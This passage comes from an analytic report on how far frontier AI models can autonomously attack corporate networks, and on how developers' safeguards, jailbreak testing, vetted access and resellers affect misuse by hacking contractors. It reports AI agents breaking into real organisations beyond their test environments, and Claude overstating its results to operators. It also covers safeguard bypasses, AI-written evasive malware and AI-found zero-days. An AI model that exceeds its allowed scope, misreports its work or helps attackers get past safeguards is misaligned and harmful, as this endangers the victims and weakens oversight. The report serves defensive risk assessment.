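The median cost of $168 is about a sixtieth of i-Soon's lowest price for a single inbox. It covers only use of the model, not staff, the initial break-in or any work needed to get past safeguards. But at that price, a contractor could afford to try dozens of networks and keep the ones where the model succeeded.

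### Academic studies and vendor claims

Researchers outside government have also tested models on Active Directory, usually on a public practice network called Game of Active Directory (GOAD). *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a prototype that lets a model plan and carry out attacks on GOAD without human direction. The prototype started with access to the network, a design called "assumed breach", and took over user accounts. An ordinary user's account gives an attacker far less access than control of a domain, so this is an early demonstration of one part of a takeover.

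GOAD is useful because anyone can repeat an experiment on it. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) uses it to test a system that combines several models. GOAD's designers filled it with deliberate weaknesses, though, and people have published solutions online that later models may have been trained on. A model could therefore score well partly from memory, which is much less likely on a privately built network like AISI's Zero Energy.

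In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent framework, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine real flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did and struggled with graphical interfaces.

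The study had only ten human testers, so the ranking could have been different if two or three other people had taken part. It measured how many weaknesses each participant found and did not test whether anyone could take over the university's network. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed activity they would otherwise have stopped, so the result is not evidence that a model framework could avoid detection there. It is good evidence that one can navigate a large, untidy network, which AISI's ranges do not include.

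The security company Cato Networks claims to have used AI to take control of a domain in 40 minutes. That is far faster than GPT-6.2 Astra's best run on Zero Energy, but the two times are not comparable, because capturing a domain can take minutes or weeks depending on how it is set up. Cato also sells network protection, so it benefits from alarming results. Until independent testers repeat the attack and count failed attempts, the result is best treated as an example of what can happen on one network.

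### When models under test broke into real organisations

In 2026 models broke into real organisations during tests that should have been confined to simulated ones. Although these incidents were not designed as experiments, they are the most direct evidence that models can attack networks outside practice environments.

The largest attack took place from 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research non-profit that investigated the agents' behaviour, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They shared what they learned through messages and files. The attack fits Irregular's mention of a recent agent swarm that kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several trust boundaries (points where one part of a system should check what it receives from another). OpenAI says that Astra, which was still unreleased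 and later solved Zero Energy, was not involved. Other models could therefore already break into a real technology company, at least in large numbers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that malware from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

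These cases show that models can gain access to systems that real companies depend on, which have quirks that simulations leave out. The success rate is unknown because nobody has published how many other systems the agents tried and failed to enter. The cases also don't show that a model took over an organisation's whole identity system. Running software on 15 machines could lead to a takeover or be only a minor incident, depending on which machines they were.

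The scale of the Hugging Face attack makes it harder to draw conclusions about contractors from it. OpenAI could run more than a thousand agents on its own computers, whereas a contractor would have to pay for them or run weaker open-weight models. A model's developer would also easily notice that many accounts working on one target. A small contractor might manage with fewer agents and more time, but the incident did not test that.

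Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended and four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so Hugging Face noticed it without a warning from OpenAI. For a contractor hoping to read a ministry's mail for months, discovery within a week would be close to failure. But nobody had asked the agents to stay hidden, so their discovery is weaker evidence of how well a model could hide if its user wanted it to.

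### What defenders change

The tests provide less evidence about avoiding detection than about any other part of a takeover, and that evidence favours defenders. Irregular tested evasion separately and found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the newer model was better at finding and exploiting flaws. This may be because developers train models to find flaws, a skill that defenders also want.

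Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI described the Zero Energy network as hardened too, yet Astra succeeded there every time. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because there is no common standard for how much protection makes a network "hardened", and Zero Energy lacked both Credential Guard and people watching for intruders. Its machines did run automated protection, so the models can cope with some defences. But they were not tested there against staff who might notice an odd sign-in at night, phone the account's owner and disconnect the machine.

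RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders for this reason. In the same research, one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in a target system. Clean test networks miss this danger, because real networks often contain the remains of earlier intrusions. For example, an organisation that patched SharePoint but never replaced its stolen keys could give a contractor's model a similar head start.

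Most of these tests also leave out the experienced person who would work with the model at a contractor. AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker, though it thinks human guidance could improve the results. Someone who knows how security teams work could stop the model before it did something likely to be detected, or tell it to wait. This may help most with evasion, where the models are weakest. But guiding the model would take up skilled labour it was supposed to save, and limit how many networks the team could attack at once.

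Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the Zero Energy test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He added that open-weight models will probably reach Astra's level of ability during 2027, because they trail frontier models by four to six months.

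The contractor's chances in the opening scenario therefore depend heavily on the target. A manufacturer that supplies an army may run Active Directory on its own servers and have nobody watching the network overnight. The tests give good reason to think that once the contractor is inside such a network, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards could often take over the rest. A foreign ministry with a round-the-clock security team and a cloud identity service is a much harder target, and success on Zero Energy is weak evidence that the model could take over its network.

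If GPT-6.2 Astra attacked at its median speed on Zero Energy, a security team would have about 15 hours to notice and respond. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening would be over by half past nine on Saturday morning, before security staff who work only on weekdays had a chance to stop it.

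## Tests of whether safeguards keep attackers out

AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy after switching off their safeguards, but a contractor who opens an ordinary account gets a much less helpful model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the standard version completed 2.4% of a set of tasks requesting proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 92% for the version open to approved defenders. The gap measures how much the safeguards block, but because the tasks represent legitimate security work, it doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold up against someone trying to get past them.

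### The layers

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, including disguised ones, so that it also declines similar requests it has never seen. Astra has a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and there it refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. On Astra, a fast classifier scans every conversation and passes anything related to hacking or biology to a slower model, which can block the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model as it writes and pause the answer if it seems about to become harmful.

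A contractor can split an attack into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several days and accounts, so developers also look at what an account does over time. OpenAI may monitor a suspicious account more closely, filter it more strictly or ban it, and it treats repeated attempts to chain exploits as a warning sign. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

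Vetted access gives approved organisations more help than the public gets. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for authorised attacks, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives trusted organisations its Mythos models for defensive work. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sells Fable to the public with strong safeguards and reserves Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for its partners.

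Several layers of safeguards work much better than one only if they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training let through 8.5% of disguised requests, as Astra's did in one OpenAI test, and a classifier caught a hypothetical 90% of those. Fewer than 1% would get past both. If the same disguise worked against both layers, the classifier would add no protection. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

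### Why hacking is hard to filter

An administrator who reads about a new SharePoint flaw may ask a model for an input that triggers it, to find out whether the organisation's own server is exposed. A contractor may send the same request, planning to use the input on a ministry's server. The difference is whether the server's owner has agreed to this use, which the model usually can't check.

Attackers are also a small minority, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests. If one in 1,000 security requests were malicious, and a classifier caught 99% of those but wrongly blocked 2% of the rest (invented figures), about 20 of every 21 blocked requests would be legitimate. Loosening the filter would help legitimate users but let more attackers through.

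According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block a margin of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic deliberately made much larger than in any earlier launch. This margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that slightly shifts the boundary of what is blocked will usually unlock something of little use to an attacker.

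When the classifiers block a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A blocked contractor still gets whatever help Opus 4.8's own safeguards allow. But Opus 4.8 never built a full exploit in the tests on Windows fixes, so the switch could be a real obstacle for a contractor who needs one.

OpenAI also filters by scale, and allows only members of its vetted programme to run large automated searches for flaws or develop chained exploits. This is sensible because an administrator checking one server rarely needs thousands of runs. Companies that want to secure a whole browser do need that many, so they have to apply for access.

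### What expert testers achieved

Expert testers have repeatedly broken strong safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Both results predate Fable 5 and Astra, and the December findings concerned biology, so they are only indirect evidence about the newest cyber safeguards.

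Models can help find weaknesses in other models' safeguards, and OpenAI uses specially built ones to test its own.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's attacking models designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To limit a similar bias, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. The test covered only refusal training, with the classifiers off, so a contractor would face more obstacles than these figures reflect.

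A contractor can also try again after a refusal, and a model that refused 91.5% of the time would refuse ten independent attempts in a row only about 41% of the time. OpenAI tested repeated attempts separately, with an attacker that adjusts its approach during the conversation and a model that passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well.

OpenAI then tested the model and its other safeguards together. It estimates that one part of this automated testing took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. Jailbreaks known from earlier testing did not lead to working exploits on ExploitBench. The search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it has added protections against them.

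At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, 200,000 hours would cost $300,000, which is what i-Soon earned from between four and 30 inboxes. A determined contractor with a rich customer might be able to afford that. The total covers the whole search, and OpenAI does not say how early the successful jailbreaks appeared, so the cost of finding one is unknown. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which outsiders can see.

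Four private companies experienced in testing OpenAI's models also attacked Astra's safeguards. To count as a serious failure, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI meant to block and leave the model competent at the task. The second condition matters because a model can accept a disguised request and then produce an exploit that does not work. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met both conditions. OpenAI's account of their work omits the hours they spent, so a contractor's customer can't use it to estimate how long breaking the safeguards would take.

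The companies had some advantages over a contractor, such as seeing which layer had blocked a request. But they had a deadline, whereas a contractor can keep trying as long as it has accounts and money. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the US Department of Commerce had issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

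According to Anthropic, the directive came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic mentions no state-linked misuse.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no additional help. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the failure while its newest product was off the market, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the older models could repeat the comparison.

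There was no agreed way to judge how serious the failure was. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, while a jailbreak that let a contractor build zero-day exploits for many products would score high on the first two.

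Before Fable's return, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary programming work. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. It also says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. The public had had only three days to look for one by then.

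### Attackers look for weaker safeguards

Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, provides some of the clearest evidence that strong safeguards push people towards other models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading US models by distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and set out to collect a stronger model's solutions.

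Zhipu's employees started with Fable but gave up on it because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then took the solutions from another US company's leading model, which Anthropic does not name, and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says the employees switched expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

The story makes Fable look good, and Anthropic competes with both Zhipu and the unnamed US company. Zhipu's needs also differed from a hacking contractor's. Distillation requires many good answers, so a safeguard that ruins a lot of them can make the effort pointless, while a contractor may need only one working exploit. Still, the attackers Palo Alto Networks followed also switched models when one didn't work for them.

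Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model too, so attackers can find weaker safeguards among a single company's models. The same may be true at OpenAI, which gives GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper and less capable relative of Astra, the safeguards it designed for GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of cyber jailbreaks, while Astra refused 91.5% of the same jailbreaks. Lighter protection is reasonable for a less dangerous model, but developers have to keep reassessing which models qualify for it.

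How much Fable's safeguards achieved depends on what Zhipu got elsewhere. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench when it came out in August, but outsiders can't tell how much of that ability came from distillation. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking abilities even if the copied answers contain little about hacking. Cyber classifiers would not stop this, because the requests look like ordinary programming. The original model's safeguards also do not carry over to the copy.

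### Access that needs no jailbreak

An attacker with a stolen key can avoid identity checks and benefit from an honest customer's good record, although the model's refusals and classifiers still apply. One extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks, and a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. If a developer applies its strictest settings only to suspicious accounts, a stolen account will not face them until the attacker's behaviour looks suspicious.

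Resellers offer a steadier supply of access. These proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people in countries the developer does not serve. Bans make this access more expensive but do not end it. The Chinese technology company Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one network can serve several customers. Alibaba wanted training data, but a contractor could buy access from the same kind of service.

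Buying from a reseller is risky for a contractor. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap Claude access, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Other resellers save conversations and sell them. A contractor's conversations could include the names of its targets, their passwords and its unpublished exploits.

Using a Chinese developer's own service did not guarantee secrecy either. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had quietly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. Through these requests, Anthropic received surveillance data from a user it thinks was connected to the Chinese army, along with working login details for a Russian government database. Any contractor that read about this would have good reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

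#### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Vetted access failed early in at least one case. Reports in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, said that outsiders had been using it without permission. According to a second-hand account in the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, a group on Discord guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and used an outside contractor's access. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models in the eight months to August, so there is no sign that the group attacked anyone with it.

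According to the blog, access to the model had expanded to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented figure) and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 78%. An intelligence service seeking access for its contractor could also try harder than a group of curious strangers, for instance by recruiting an employee.

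### How long open-weight models stay behind

The further open-weight models lag behind closed models, the longer the closed models' safeguards matter. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

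AISI matched each open-weight model with an older closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates to estimate the lag. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of about seven months. AISI gives the longer lag less weight because it is based on fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than it estimated.

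Safeguards hardly affected these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals with little effort. Price was no obstacle either. At advertised rates, a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress, but a contractor could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt.

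The range is roughly unchanged by later results. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without resistance. Estimates for GLM-5.3, released in August, also fall between four and seven months.

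AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, a downloadable equivalent of Astra would arrive between January and April 2027, in line with Haigh's forecast. Defenders with access to Astra would have until then to find and fix the flaws it can detect.

### What strict safeguards cost defenders

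Safeguards that slow contractors also slow defenders. Hugging Face's responders ran into refusals when they sought AI help with the July 2026 break-in. Investigators have to examine malicious code and work out how an exploit behaved, and a classifier may fail to distinguish that work from preparing an attack. The intruders were AI agents running without the usual production safeguards, so the restrictions held back only the defenders. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards create more friction than it ultimately intends and may interrupt work not directly related to security.

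Defenders are usually told to apply for vetted access, and OpenAI's figures support this advice. With the Daybreak Blue tier, Astra completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching flaws, and its completion rate for authorised attack simulations rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Approved users still do not get an unrestricted model, as Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests outside the tier's intended scope. Anthropic similarly thinks that, for advanced biology, only programmes for trusted users can provide the most capable models safely, because classifiers cannot reliably identify an expert's intent.

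However, organisations need OpenAI's approval before an emergency, because a small manufacturer that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for OpenAI to check its credentials. Organisations without security staff are the least likely to have applied in advance, and may have to rely on a security company that already has access or on an open-weight model.

Vetting also has to distinguish defenders from hacking contractors, who often have similar credentials. Sichuan Silence was a security company whose researcher entered hacking contests, and one of the Changsha operators had been an intern at a well-known Chinese security firm. OpenAI says it is taking extra steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and countries. These restrictions should exclude most known Chinese contractors, along with many honest Chinese defenders, but they are less useful against a front company in a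 country that OpenAI trusts.

A contractor that cannot get approval could try to steal an approved account, which would be far more useful than an ordinary one. OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members to turn on Advanced Account Security before using Daybreak Blue.

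## Misuse observed by AI developers and security companies

Attackers who get past a model's safeguards can still leave a record. AI developers search their users' requests for signs of hacking, security companies investigate break-ins at their customers, and careless attackers leave servers or chat logs where researchers can find them. Since late 2025, these records have revealed a series of detailed cases of people using AI models to attack real organisations. Several come close to matching two or three of the scenario's five steps, but no published case combines a contractor, a jailbroken frontier model and a new exploit against a sign-in or email system.

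### The campaign that ran on Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

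The group had built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine security work, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their customers' defences. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Claude mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tried passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes that let another operator take over. Anthropic thinks the group later handed its access to other teams, much as a contractor would to a customer.

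Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, the campaign sent several requests per second, which no human team could do by hand. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was at most about 14% in either example. Time is a poor measure of contribution, though, because decisions that take an operator only minutes, such as picking a ministry with useful secrets or stopping an intrusion before someone notices it, can determine whether the operation produces anything of value.

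Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to spend time checking its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but that finding was about 2025 models. Newer models have completed long simulated attacks that no model could finish then.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing tools, and Anthropic doesn't report any zero-days. Anthropic later scored the campaign 100, the maximum on its risk scale, even though the group used about as many techniques as attackers rated medium risk. The high score came from how an AI agent chained those techniques together.

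Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for its thin technical evidence. It names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that defenders use to find the same intruder on their own systems. Other companies couldn't use the report to confirm the campaign or check the figure of 80–90%. Anthropic had good reasons to protect the victims' names, and it published the low success rate and the model's mistakes, even though they make the story less impressive. Later cases from Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft make this method much more plausible, but they don't confirm the details of this campaign.

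### The Changsha operators

The published case closest to the opening scenario is GTG-10007, Anthropic's name for the group in Changsha that kept Claude searching for zero-days. Two of its members were undergraduates in computing and communication engineering at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic does not accuse either company of involvement, but the case shows that at least one person was already using AI this way while seeking work in the industry that includes contractors such as Sichuan Silence.

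The team ran parallel efforts to attack organisations, scout foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, look for flaws in security products, write malware and gather intelligence. A lead agent divided large jobs among many others. The system saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so some of the work continued while the team was away. Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule to collect public material, including US military documents and contract notices, and a separate process turned it into summaries written like intelligence reports.

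The team's exploit research mainly targeted a major product that organisations install to detect intruders. The team found several previously unknown flaws in it and confirmed them in its laboratory. It also built working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. Claude examined an appliance's software, suggested where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit and tried it on a laboratory copy, then revised the exploit until it worked.

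One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, though the laboratory tests make it likely that some were. Even three or four a month would be a lot for a team that included students. Help Net Security reports that Google counted an average of eight zero-day exploits a month in 2025. The comparison is rough because attackers never use many of the flaws that researchers find.

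The group targeted about fifty organisations in fields including education, energy and finance, as well as several governments. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company and got into a retailer's live systems, where it showed it could make changes. It also retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The group tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at several government organisations, but Anthropic describes these only as attempts.

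None of this research targeted sign-in, email or document systems. A flaw in a network-edge appliance can let an intruder in, and a flaw in detection software might help the intruder stay hidden. Either would help a contractor reach the identity system, but neither alone gives access to a ministry's mailboxes. The same method could in principle work on a self-hosted SharePoint server.

The choice of victims fits the scenario less well. The automated work covered targets around the world, but the operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China, so the Southeast Asian records presumably came from an automated workflow. A company working for a Chinese foreign intelligence service would be expected to focus its hands-on work abroad. The operators may instead have been practicing, committing ordinary crimes or working for a domestic police customer, as i-Soon did.

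Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a government client. The material that the agents collected matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities. However, Chinese freelancers, allegedly including Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, have gathered data in the hope of finding a buyer, and this team may have done the same. The case is good evidence that a small team can use a commercial model to produce exploits, but it does little to show that a government was paying for them.

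The operators didn't need the best model. All the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which anyone in a supported country could buy. Safeguards on a more capable model such as Mythos would not have stopped work the group was already doing with a weaker one.

### Email and sign-in tokens taken without a new exploit

A Russian group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 obtained foreign officials' email, which is what the customer in the scenario wants, without exploiting the email software. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which read Microsoft executives' email in 2023. The group appears to be part of the Russian state's own espionage effort rather than a contractor, so the case is included only for comparison.

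The group used device code phishing. Some devices, such as televisions, let people sign in by typing a short code into a web page on their phone. An attacker can start that process on their own device and trick someone else into entering the code. The victim uses the real sign-in page and completes any second check, and the service then signs the attacker in. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and an intergovernmental body. It used Claude to build the phishing platform, carry out parts of the intrusions and register its own devices in victims' tenants to keep its access.

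In another intrusion, the group stole credentials for the remote-access system of a North African government technology authority and used them to take over the server that managed the organisation's accounts. It copied the full credential database, along with more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. The intrusion effectively gave the group access to the whole network.

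GTG-20006 also used AI to make its malware harder to detect. Agents checked whether security products recognised the group's programs and, if so, changed and rebuilt them until the products no longer did. Google and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both observed that agent frameworks are noisy, but this case shows that a skilled team can also use AI for quieter work. Even when antivirus software doesn't recognise a program, defenders can still detect it from its network activity.

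An account Microsoft published in July 2026 supports part of this case. It describes how the attackers used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests, a method Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic published the names of the group's malware, which other defenders can look for.

An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied a store of active sign-ins containing over 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD (now Entra ID) from more than 40 organisations' tenants. The operation took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

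Tokens expire, and Anthropic does not report how many of the 2,100 sets still worked or what they gave access to. The theft exposed 40 organisations' tenants, but the criminals may have been able to take over far fewer. As in the ConnectWise attack, the weak point was a supplier that held many customers' access in one place.

In another ShinyHunters intrusion, the operators went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Anthropic notes that the operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and let the model handle the details. With the same help, a contractor could work through many more unfamiliar networks than its staff could study.

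### Zero-days that attackers found with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, and this may have prevented the attacks.

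Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and build the exploit, though it does not think the model was its own Gemini. It bases that confidence on the exploit script, which contained long explanatory comments, unusually neat textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one helped find the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Nobody has published the conversation with the model, which would settle the question.

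The programmer had written an exception into the sign-in code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. The flaw didn't cause a crash, so automated tools that look for crashes and unsafe input would probably have missed it. Google thinks models are good at noticing such contradictions because they can work out what the programmer intended, but observes that they struggle with the complicated authorisation rules of enterprise software.

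Google's case makes it credible that a model could find a sign-in flaw in simple, readable software, but a model that succeeds there could still fail on Entra ID. The administration tool in Google's case was a single open-source program whose code contained both the rule and its exception, while the flaw Dirk-jan Mollema found in Entra ID depended on how several closed services worked together.

A second case has better evidence of the model's role, because Anthropic could see the work. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common system for running websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password and worked against at least four sites. Over the whole campaign, the hacktivist breached at least 14 of 42 targets. The case shows that one person with a model's help could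 develop an exploit for a new flaw and use it on real victims, though WordPress sites are generally much easier targets than a ministry's email server.

Google also found state-linked groups trying to use AI to develop exploits. North Korea's APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published flaws and check exploits. Other attackers experimented with a Chinese bug-reporting site's collection of more than 85,000 past flaws, which can guide a model's search. Google gives no count of successful intrusions from either effort, so these cases are stronger evidence that attackers want AI help than that it has produced results for them.

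Claims Journal (2026) reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called the May findings the likely "tip of the iceberg". His guess is reasonable because an attacker can remove the telltale comments from a script in seconds, but nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected.

### Known flaws turned into attacks

By November, the clearest progress was in attacks on known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers exploit_agent, the framework that compared patched and unpatched web applications and launched its own exploits. Help Net Security reports that one of the Russian comments in the framework's configuration described the work as a pilot, and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

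The server also held data stolen from victims, but the framework may not have been used to steal it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google has not disclosed the number of victims or explicitly established that one of the framework's exploits led to the stolen data. The server also contained password-guessing tools, so the attackers may have got in by guessing passwords instead. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's authors, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying that the attackers had automated the whole process, up to using the exploit to gain unauthorised access to organisations. If she is right, the framework worked at least sometimes, but its success rate is unknown.

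Google thinks models are especially effective with known flaws because attackers can give them the fix, release notes, published research and sample exploits, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

The security company GreyNoise found that an attacker had used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and launch exploits against vulnerable servers running software from PaperCut, an Australian maker of print-management software. NDTV reports that the attacker broke into at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to control of the first victim's server in just under four hours. Once the wider attack began, the attacker breached at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds.

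The attacker collected credentials from 280 victims and operating-system or domain secrets from 147, about 37% of the organisations. Domain secrets can help an intruder reach Active Directory, so the campaign extended somewhat beyond the first server. The published figures don't show how many victims lost control of their whole network. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software but used a DeepSeek model, so the refusal training in OpenAI's own models did not apply.

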